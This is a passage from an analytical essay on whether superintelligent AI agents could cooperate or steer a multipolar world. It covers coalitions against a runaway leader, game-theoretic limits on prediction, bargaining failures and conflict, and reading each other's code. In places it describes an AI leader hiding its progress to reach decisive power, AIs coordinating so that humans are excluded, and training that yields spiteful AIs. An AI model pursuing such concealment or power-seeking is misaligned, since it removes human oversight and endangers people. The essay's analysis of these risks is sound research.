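Weaker rivals might also hope to bargain with the leader. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humans and a much more capable AI, and the reasoning carries over to a leader and its rivals. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which for the weaker side can be less than it had before the leader pulled ahead. Suppose the weaker side needs a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. A leader that is indifferent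 to them and can produce 95% as much without their help would rather lose the help than give up a tenth. If the leader doesn't need their help at all, they can get that tenth only if they are able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce, or if the leader cares about them.

All this assumes that the others fail to stop the leader in time, and they have a strong reason to try. Millidge compares the situation to multiplayer strategy games, in which a player who grows faster than the rest soon faces an alliance. In the ten-agent contest, a leader twice as capable as each rival can beat any one of them, but the nine together have more than four times its capability. Steep returns to capability help a leader against separate rivals, but they help a coalition even more. If influence is proportional to the square of capability, the leader's share is 31% against nine separate rivals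 and less than 5% against nine that pool their capability (4 against 81).

The coalition has to form before the leader outgrows it. If the leader keeps doubling relative to its rivals, it goes from matching one of them to matching all nine in a little over three doublings. That leaves about 19 months if each doubling takes six months, but about three weeks if each takes a week. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* uses "escape velocity" for the point at which a leader's power sustains itself before the others can recognise the threat, coordinate and respond. The post's historical examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which all expanded quickly and then slowed enough for their enemies to combine, as even the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany.

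Superintelligent rivals could presumably negotiate much faster than diplomats did in the 1940s. But the leader would be fast too, and it could hide its progress or offer concessions to keep the others from acting. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that the first foreign inspections of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme came two years after a defector revealed it. In AI, a delay of even a few months might be enough for the leader to break the deadlock. Each member of the coalition may also prefer to let the others take the risks, although this is less tempting when failing to stop the leader would mean losing everything.

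If the coalition succeeds, it restores the balance of power, and the original problem returns. In Millidge's games, the players usually end up in two almost equal alliances that fight each other until the end. Millidge suggests that real AIs might do better by agreeing to divide the universe in proportion to their power, because, unlike the players of such games, they can want things other than relative power. This would require them to agree on more than stopping the leader.

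## Whether superintelligent agents could understand their world well enough to steer it

To escape the dilemma by agreement, agents have to work out which joint plan would make things better. Intelligence should help with this more than with any other part of the argument for escape. But the comment that raised the question suggested that the world might be too complex even for the smartest agents in it.

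An agent that becomes smarter gets better at predicting the weather, because the weather doesn't become more complex as the agent improves. But much of what matters in a multipolar world is what the other agents do, and in the thought experiment they become smarter too. They consider more options, look further ahead and plan around the predictions they expect others to make, which may make them harder to predict.

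The game of matching pennies is a simple example of the problem. Two players each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. If A shows heads 60% of the time, B can show tails every time and win 60% of the rounds. A can prevent B from gaining an advantage only by choosing at random, with equal chances of heads and tails. Even a superintelligent B that knew everything about how A decides would then win only half the rounds on average.

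Unpredictability is useful mainly when one agent's gain is another's loss, for example when a power is choosing where to attack. But drivers want other drivers to know which side of the road they will use, and a player in the prisoner's dilemma can easily predict that a rational opponent will confess.

Even so, interaction between agents adds complexity quickly. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) uses Texas Hold'em poker as an example. Without betting, the two-player game has about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and each additional player multiplies that number by roughly a thousand. Adding simplified betting to the two-player game enlarges it about as much as adding two more players. Bets are also harder to reason about than cards, because a bet reveals something about a player's hand but may be a bluff. Manheim concludes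 that control of a system will be imperfect whenever the system is more complex than the controller's model of it.

Any agent smaller than the world it lives in must have imperfect control over that world, but imperfect control can still be very good. Manheim notes that AI became superhuman at two-player no-limit poker without coming close to solving the game fully. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of how the air moves.

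### Learning to predict agents like oneself

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each one a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. If the truth is on the list, game theorists say that the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. Its predictions then eventually become accurate, however unlikely the truth seemed at first. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if all the players in an endlessly repeated game have a grain of truth about each other's strategies, and act optimally on their beliefs, their play eventually comes very close to a Nash equilibrium.

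Making the list is the hard part. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until it sees a defection, and will defect from then on. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's list contains the truth about the other. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer on it. Adding that response would change the best response again, and so on. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning to predict, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

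They can't just simulate each other either, because A's simulation of B would have to include B's simulation of A, and so on forever. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, offers a theoretical solution. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is consistent.

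Leike and colleagues used this device to construct a list that includes every strategy a computer can carry out, along with the best responses to beliefs about the list itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller proof that Bayesian agents converge on a near-equilibrium if they use such a list and know which repeated game they are playing. It is therefore logically possible for equally intelligent agents to learn to predict each other.

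The solution assumes, though, that agents can consult a reflective oracle, which no computer can run. A program can only approximate one, by giving provisional answers that eventually settle, with no sign of when they have. The solution also assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle. Where several sets of mutual expectations would be consistent, the oracle selects one, and every agent knows which. Real agents would have to arrive at shared expectations in some other way.

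The agents can also fail if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads and wins only a third of the rounds. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each starts with a strong belief that departing from its routine would lead to permanent disaster, so neither tries. Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while. This makes agents experiment enough to learn, but it is less attractive in a world where some experiments start wars.

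Even if all this worked, the agents might still fail to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the shorter list, the two players learn to predict each other, then either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

Foster and Young reached a more pessimistic result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In their version of matching pennies, the players win snacks and drinks instead of money, and neither knows how much the other values each prize. A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If the values can be any numbers within some range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so each player always prefers one side. But if both players chose a definite side and predicted correctly, the one who expected to lose would have switched, so at least one of them must be predicting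 badly.

This simple version of the argument assumes players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who look ahead and to any method of learning from observed actions. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that predictions are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

The result assumes that players act on even the smallest difference in value and see only each other's actions. Wyeth and colleagues avoid it because their setting rules out arbitrary small changes in payoffs, and the oracle can create exact ties. Superintelligent agents might avoid it by disclosing their payoffs or letting others inspect how they work. They may also not need such detailed predictions. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour can look regular to an observer even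 when the players fail to predict each other. Averages are often enough for steering. For example, a government can estimate what a sales tax will raise without knowing what any particular person will buy.

Agents may also find each other easier to predict if they are alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. If two AIs come from the same base model, whatever one learns about itself is evidence about the other. The paper's agents expect some similarity from the start, because they give simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability, and a world with two similar agents is simpler to describe than a world with two different ones. Two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma can each take their own choice as evidence of the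 other's, and so cooperate.

This eases the original difficulty, because an agent that becomes smarter also becomes a better model of its equally smart rivals. But the most general version of the theory still relies on reflective oracles, and rivals with different training may not be very similar. Similarity also helps less when the agents want opposite things. Two copies of one AI playing matching pennies would understand each other perfectly, but each would choose at random, so neither could predict the other's move.

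### The cost of calculating an equilibrium

Even if the agents know all of each other's goals and options, they may be unable to work out what will happen. John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou gave evidence that reaching an equilibrium takes prohibitively long in some games.

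The evidence is that the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a class of problems called PPAD. Each problem in the class resembles a search through an enormous building in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit. The search starts in a room with an exit but no entrance. Following the doors can never lead back to a room already visited, so the path must end somewhere, which guarantees that a solution exists. But the number of rooms can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

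Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players, according to the summary of earlier work in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026). It is easy if one player's gain is always the other's loss. But *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that when two teams of two are opposed in this way, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if a close approximation is enough. A world with two rival alliances may therefore be harder to analyse than one with two rival agents. Equilibria can also be hard to find when agents have common interests. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves a similar hardness result, for a smaller class of problems, about networks of agents who want to coordinate with their neighbours and have only two options each.

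If no computer can find an equilibrium quickly, the agents can't be sure of reaching one quickly by trial and error, because trial and error is itself a way of computing it. Faster thinking may not help much. If the time needed doubles with each additional option, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more options in the same time, and superintelligent agents might well think of more than 20 new ones.

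Superintelligent agents might still be able to steer their world despite these results. Most computer scientists believe that PPAD problems take a long time to solve, but nobody has proved it. The results also concern the worst cases, and many real situations may be much easier. And agents can improve on the present without calculating an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it takes a few seconds to find the equilibrium and the outcome that is better for both players.

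The problem can also become easier if agents follow a shared signal, as drivers follow traffic lights. In a correlated equilibrium, the signal recommends an action to each agent, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A computer can quickly find such an equilibrium for a game small enough to write out as a table. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves that in games with a sequence of moves, finding a correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. That could still be very hard, so a shared signal does not remove every kind of complexity.

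### Chaos and crowds of forecasters

Some systems are hard to forecast even when nobody in them is trying to be unpredictable. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so any error in measuring the present eventually ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every day, an agent that measures the present a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about ten days further ahead, and one that measures it a million times more accurately gains only about twenty. This limit applies to any forecaster, however intelligent, because it comes from incomplete information about the present.

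Chaos rules out detailed forecasts, but it leaves many averages predictable. Nobody can say what the weather in London will be on a particular day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chaos also doesn't prevent steering by frequent correction. A cyclist can't predict every gust of wind, but can stay on the road by responding to each one.

It is unclear whether a society of superintelligent agents would be chaotic. Rupprecht and Vural (2017), in *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, simulated 5,000 agents moving around a square in search of a resource. Some agents moved in the direction in which the resource increased most steeply. Others predicted how the resource would change as everybody consumed it, and revised their predictions repeatedly to account for each other's plans. When all the agents were predictors, those that looked further ahead made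 less reliable predictions and consumed less. In mixed populations, predicting was an advantage only while predictors were a minority. The most far-sighted predictors lost their advantage once there were about 1,650 of them. As they revised their plans, predictors often switched back and forth between the same rich patches, which were crowded with other predictors.

In this simulation, foresight helps an agent more when few others have it, so giving it to everyone may help nobody. But the simulated agents follow a fixed procedure and can't talk to each other. Superintelligent agents would presumably notice that they were all heading for the same patch, and could agree on who goes where.

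### Optimising against others who adapt

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that extreme capability is not enough. Its hypothetical example involves three rival AI booking systems in San Francisco in 2027 that learn to make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms respond to the apparent demand. Every system does what its designers asked, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

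A problem has endogenous non-stationarity if deploying an AI changes how the world works, or the rewards the AI receives, because others adapt to the AI, so a change in the weather would not count. The train-test-deploy gap is the AI's performance on historical data minus its performance in the world that results from its deployment. The booking systems have a large gap because they learned from data from before restaurants started to overbook.

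Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation self-undermining when changes that improve performance on historical data worsen it after deployment. Their appendix divides the effect of a change into its direct effect if everyone else carries on as before and the effect of everyone else's response. If the direct effect is +3 and the effect of the response is −5, the change looks like a gain of 3 in training but produces a loss of 2 after deployment.

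The appendix proves only that this happens under certain conditions. Others must respond in their own interest, and their responses must vary smoothly with the AI's behaviour. The change must be an improvement if others don't respond, and their responses must be harmful to the AI and large enough. The result then follows from the chain rule of calculus, and amounts to saying that a gain disappears if the losses it causes are bigger. What matters most for superintelligence is whether more capable agents provoke larger responses. Trivedi and colleagues argue informally that they do, but the proposition does not establish it. Sometimes others' responses help, as when they adopt a standard that an agent has introduced. An agent that expected a response worth −5 would also not make the change.

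Trivedi and colleagues reply that no amount of capability would let an agent predict all the responses. The agent's own deployment creates new situations, others may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many combinations of possible reactions to predict. They point to financial markets, where traders remove patterns by exploiting them, and to epidemics, where forecasts change how people behave.

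These obstacles don't always prevent accurate prediction. Suppose a health agency knows that if it forecasts x thousand cases, people will take enough care to bring the actual number to 90 − x/2 thousand. It can forecast 60,000 and be right, because the forecast already allows for the reaction. In matching pennies, no forecast of a player's move stays right once both players know it, though a forecast of the probabilities can. A forecast that turns out wrong can still steer events successfully, if the warning of an epidemic makes people stay at home and so prevents the epidemic. And the number of combinations matters less if agents can ignore most of the differences between those combinations. A thousand agents who each decide whether to race have more possible combinations of choices than there are atoms in the observable universe, but if only the number of racers matters, there are 1,001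 cases to consider.

### Rules in place of forecasts

Perhaps the best reply to the worry about complexity is that agents don't have to forecast a complex world if they can agree on rules that make it simpler. A town can set a speed limit knowing only that slower cars cause fewer deaths, without predicting who will drive where. Everyone else can then plan on cars being slow.

The same could work for robot factories. If they double every year, there will be about a million times as many after twenty years, and it might be impossible to predict where they will be or what they will make. If the agents cap growth at 10% a year, there will be at most 6.7 times as many, or 2.7 times with a 5% cap, whatever the owners want and however cleverly they compete. The agents can therefore influence the outcome without a detailed forecast, provided they can count factories and enforce the cap.

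Trivedi and colleagues also want researchers to design institutions rather than rely on prediction by a single AI. But they warn that a capable AI can study the rules and find gaps faster than regulators can close them. They give the example of tax authorities, who keep revising how they choose whom to audit while taxpayers revise how they file. A cap on the number of factories might lead owners to build bigger factories, or machines that the rule's definition of a factory doesn't cover. So people who write rules still have to forecast how others will evade the rules.

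That is a smaller task than predicting the whole future, and after the swap the regulators would be as intelligent as everyone else. They might still be at a disadvantage, because they have to close every important gap while an evader needs to find only one. But they can correct a rule that fails if they notice in time.

How much time they have depends on how fast the world changes, and L Rudolf L and a reader disagreed about that in the comments on the scenario. The reader found it strange that AI progress seemed to slow down around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that it doesn't slow down, but people hardly notice AIs getting smarter because the AIs still have to wait for expensive experiments and "basically nothing is bottlenecked by raw intelligence anymore". The reader agreed that there would be bottlenecks but expected them to matter much less. The reader estimated that a robot economy that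 grows like grass would take only a year or two to get, whereas the scenario seems to have robots doubling about once a year for decades.

Neither of them was discussing whether agents could steer the result. If L Rudolf L is right, even more intelligence would do little to speed up the economy but could help agents design better rules. If the reader is right, the rules may come too late. Suppose a cap takes six months to negotiate. If robots doubled every year, there would be about 1.4 times as many by the time it took effect. Grass can double in a week or less, and if robots doubled every week, there would be about 67 million times as many, unless they ran out of materials first. In that case, the agents would have to agree on the cap before the boom began, when they had the least experience of what they were trying to control.

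## Why rational agents can still end up worse off than they need to

Agents who understand their world well can still miss an outcome they would all prefer, and war is the best-studied case. War destroys things that both sides want. If both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to those terms now and avoid the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what could stop perfectly rational states from reaching such an agreement.

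In Fearon's example, two sides can split $100 however they agree. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range exists even if one side is much stronger, as long as the sides can divide the prize finely enough and don't enjoy gambling.

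So the first premise of the argument for escape, that some outcome within reach is better for everyone, usually holds for wars. It probably also holds for other costly contests, such as a race in which rivals spend most of their resources outgrowing each other. Because such outcomes exist, some familiar explanations of war are incomplete. For example, the lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose to fight when both could do better.

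Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extends Fearon's answer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Rational agents can end up in conflict for four reasons:

- They have private information about their strength or their willingness to fight, and reasons not to disclose it.
- They can't make credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others have good reason to believe.
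- They miscoordinate, for example by committing themselves to incompatible demands.
- At least one of them has goals that make the conflict worthwhile in itself, so that no other outcome is better for everyone.

Clifton believes this list is complete except for a few implausible cases. The argument is that agents who know each other's goals and strengths, can make binding promises that depend on what others do, and can draw lots together always have a peaceful equilibrium available if there is anything to gain from one. Agents who fight anyway must lack one of those things or have failed to settle on the same equilibrium. The agents in each case on the list are rational, so a smarter agent would not avoid these conflicts just by making fewer mistakes.

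The "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* credits Allan Dafoe with the name. Clifton replies that an AI capable of starting a destructive conflict may not be capable of avoiding one. AIs might develop weapons before they develop ways to prove their intentions, or might not risk taking time to become more transparent while their rivals race ahead. These problems arise during a transition, and agents far beyond human level may no longer face them. But Clifton also suggests that others may be able to discover a complex civilisation's willingness to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of it, and that problem could last.

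### Private information

Greater intelligence should remove unjustified optimism, one common cause of war. If both sides in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon points out that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If they disagree only because war is complicated, at least one of them has reasoned badly.

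In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree more than human adversaries do, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because they may analyse evidence very differently from each other. Superintelligent rivals with different training might have a milder version of this problem.

Disagreement is harder to resolve when the two sides have different information. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own largely untested army. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

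An example shows how this can lead to war without anyone miscalculating. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. A is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.5 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.8 chance, and only A knows which. B makes one offer, which A can accept or fight over. A weak A expects 40 from fighting and a strong A expects 70, so B has two sensible offers, 40 and 70.

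| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |
| 40 | A accepts, B keeps 60 | A fights, B expects 10 | 35 |

B offers 40, and they fight half the time. B knows the exact odds of war and takes the risk because the chance to get a weak A to settle for 40 is worth it. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that explaining why a particular war broke out under such conditions is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

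B can't solve the problem by asking A how strong it is, because if B offered 70 whenever A claimed to be strong, a weak A would make the same claim. When Russia warned in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, German leaders had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops or taking other steps that a less determined state would avoid. But such signals are often convincing because they risk war.

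Giving one agent more information may even do harm. Suppose A doesn't know its own strength either. It then expects 55 from fighting, B offers 55, and there is no war. If A alone learns its strength, it still gets 55 on average (40 when weak and 70 when strong), but B's average falls from 45 to 35 because A's knowledge sometimes leads to war. If B learns A's strength too, B can make the right offer each time, so there is no war and the averages are again 55 and 45.

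So it matters whether intelligence helps agents more with uncovering secrets or with keeping them, and there is no obvious reason it should favour uncovering them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the presence of a well-informed AI leaves a defender worse off. The defender would do better if the AI could commit to silence, but once the AI knows the facts, it has an incentive to disclose them.

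If A can prove its strength, a strong A has nothing to lose by doing so. B can then treat silence as a sign of weakness, and the two avoid war. Clifton notes that this doesn't always work, because the proof may reveal a secret weapon or a vulnerability. In that case, A also needs B to make a binding promise not to exploit what it learns.

### The limits of bargaining

Different bargaining rules can also help. If B had to choose between offering 70 and fighting straight away, it would offer 70, because fighting an opponent of unknown strength gives it only 25 on average. But if a weak A had only a 0.2 chance of winning, no bargaining rules could guarantee peace unless A could prove its strength or an outsider added to the prize. A strong A still wouldn't accept less than 70, and any rules that always produced peace would have to give a weak A just as much, since it could pretend to be strong.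 That would leave B with at most 30, but it could expect 40 from fighting.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a famous result of this kind about a seller and a buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The theorem assumes that:

- the two values are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere in some range
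- the two ranges overlap
- both traders care only about their average gain
- either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose
- nobody outside subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining rules can ensure that the object is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. The seller has a reason to exaggerate its value, and the buyer has a reason to understate it. Paying both of them enough to be honest would cost more than the trade is worth.

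For example, suppose each trader's value for the object is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best possible rules, a sale takes place only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. The traders miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales but only about 16% of the total gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. Under one good set of rules, both traders name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If the object is worth $50 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller does best to ask for about $58 and the buyer does best to offer about $48, so there is no sale.

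The theorem assumes that both traders play as well as possible, and it holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be". More intelligence therefore can't help unless it changes one of the theorem's conditions. Agents could do this by finding ways to prove what things are worth to them. The theorem can also fail if the traders' values are related or limited to a few possible amounts. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller who values the object at either 1 or 4 and a buyer who values it at either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale.

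The losses also shrink as the number of traders grows. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, studied how quickly this happens, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many later results showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient in very large markets. A thousand agents trading computer chips might therefore lose little to secrecy, but two powers dividing up the solar system would not get this benefit because they have nobody else to trade with.

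There is some evidence that capability reduces these losses without ending them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models conduct 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer knew more than the seller about demand for a product. The models agreed 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. The delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how heavily it was penalized. Before counting delay, the most capable models captured 98.9% of the possible gains and the least capable 91%, though the most capable also took more rounds.

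### Inability to commit

Private information can't explain every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually know each other's strength well. And before Britain went to war in 1939, it became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

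In the next example, both sides know everything. Two prizes of 100 are at stake, one now and one later. A war now settles who gets both, and each side loses 10 in any war, whoever wins. A has a 0.8 chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 0.3 by the time of the later prize.

If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. B can offer A the whole first prize to keep the peace. But B can expect 60 from fighting over the later prize (0.7 × 100 − 10), so it won't leave A more than 40 of it. Peace therefore gives A at most 140, so A attacks, and B expects only 30 from the war.

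Both would be better off if B could bind itself to give A 60 of the later prize. A would get 160 instead of 150, and B would get 40 instead of 30. But when the time came, B would rather fight for 60 than keep its promise and get 40. A knows this, so the promise is worthless. This can happen even if B isn't unusually greedy or dishonest. As Fearon explains, the declining side may attack even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

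More foresight makes this war more likely. If A wrongly believed its chance of winning would stay at 0.8, it would accept 76 of the first prize and expect the same again later. A would eventually regret accepting, but there would be no war and nothing would be destroyed.

Under Powell's general condition, peace breaks down in this way if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the total cost of war. In the example, that amount rises from 30 to 60, while war costs the two sides only 20. If A's chance fell to 0.5 instead of 0.3, B could secure only 40 later, and A could get as much as 160 from peace.

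This condition is worrying for a world of fast-improving AIs. Goldstein expects sudden jumps in capability and AI self-improvement to produce large, rapid shifts in power. Gradual shifts are less dangerous because the two sides can keep adjusting their agreement as their strengths change. Superintelligent agents might be able to adjust much faster than human diplomats, which would help if their power also changed smoothly, but not if a breakthrough shifted it overnight.

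Uncertainty about goals can make the problem worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state about to gain a decisive advantage through AI and a rival that must decide whether to fight first. The leading state may not want to violate the rival's sovereignty, but the rival can't tell, because a state with hostile plans would also claim to be peaceful.

The rising side can sometimes keep the peace by giving up some of its future strength. For example, European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals gain some too. But it is hard to bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Goldstein gives the example of granting an AI a limited right to improve itself. An AI that uses this right becomes stronger and can then demand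 more. Deals over computer chips or electricity could have the same problem.

An advantage to striking first can also make peace unstable, even if neither side's strength is changing. Suppose two equal sides dispute a prize of 100, each has a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks first, and each loses 10 by fighting. Each expects 60 from a surprise attack, and no peaceful split can give both of them 60. Both would prefer 50 each to attacking at the same moment, which would give each an expected 40, but neither can trust the other to wait. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff in town. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate in a later round.

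Fearon doubts that such an advantage has often caused wars by itself, since the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. It could matter more between AIs if a successful cyberattack could disable a rival within minutes. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Wars in the basic version almost always began in the first round. Having more than two powers raised the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points.

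Greater intelligence alone would not enable the agents in these examples to make binding commitments, because they already understand their situation perfectly and still cannot commit. It could help them invent a way to do so, perhaps by letting others read their code. Without such a method, a more intelligent agent's promises are no more believable than a less intelligent agent's, and it may be better at finding ways around them.

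### Prizes that cannot be split

Two powers might both want something they can't divide, such as a holy site or a throne. Fearon thinks this rarely prevents a deal, because one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose a site is worth 100, A would win a war over it with a probability of 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still expect 30 from fighting. The lottery therefore works only if something makes the loser accept the result, and agents who could bind themselves to do so would not need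 to fight over an indivisible prize. Powell makes the same point about agents who enjoy gambling, since they can gamble without going to war.

### When there is no shared gain to find

In all these conflicts, there is another outcome that both sides would prefer. The first premise fails if there is no such outcome. This can happen without hostility, for example when drift suits the owner of the fastest-growing robot factories and nobody can offer that owner anything better.

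More disturbingly, spite can shrink or eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two equal sides, A and B, dispute a prize of 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. If they care only about their own shares, both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to fighting. Now suppose each loses half a point of satisfaction for every point the other receives. The range shrinks to between about 47 and 53. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own, the range disappears. Even an equal split is then no better than war for either side, because each side's satisfaction at the other's loss fully offsets its own loss.

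An unforgiving agent can have the same effect. It would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If two such agents each insist on 60 of the 100, there is no settlement that both prefer to endless conflict.

Clifton considers these extremes unlikely, but milder versions also matter because they narrow the bargaining range, which makes private information or a shift in power more likely to cause a war. Training could produce such preferences. Suppose an AI in a competitive game can give up one point to make its opponent lose three. If developers keep whichever AI scores higher than its opponent, they reward the sacrifice, and after many rounds they may have an AI that values its opponent's losses for their own sake. An AI might also learn people's spite along with the rest of their preferences.

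Better reasoning alone won't remove an agent's spite, because a spiteful agent can use that reasoning to do more harm. Intelligence might lead some agents to reconsider what they want, but the thought experiment is about agents whose goals differ as much as the humans' did. Developers can do more about spite, since they can change the training that produces it.

Two agents whose goals look completely opposed may still both gain from a compromise. Suppose each cares only about ruling alone. If one is certain to win any war, no compromise is available. But if they are equally strong and a war has a 10% chance of destroying them both, each has a 45% chance of ruling after a war and a 50% chance if they toss a coin for control. Both therefore prefer the coin toss, as long as the loser can't go back on the deal.

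With many agents, a single spiteful one may not matter. If nine out of ten would gain from a limit on robot factories and the tenth enjoys watching the others waste their resources, the nine can agree without it. But they would need to be able to stop the tenth from outgrowing them, and if every agent has a veto, the tenth can block the limit.

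## Reading each other's code, binding commitments and merging

A government that promises to hold back in an arms race can't easily prove that it will, because nobody can directly check what its leaders intend. If a computer program makes the decision, the other side may be able to read the program first. This is the best reason to expect that superintelligent agents could make binding agreements where human governments fail to.

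The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a strong version of this claim in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argues that sufficiently advanced AIs will coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about what that code probably contains, so a group of them can behave like a single agent. Humans couldn't take part, he says, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He doesn't explain in detail how this coordination would work, but game theorists have worked it out for simple cases.

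### Programs that read each other

In the robot race, the two powers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each power submits a program to decide for it, and each program receives the other's source code before deciding. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither power would gain by submitting a different one.

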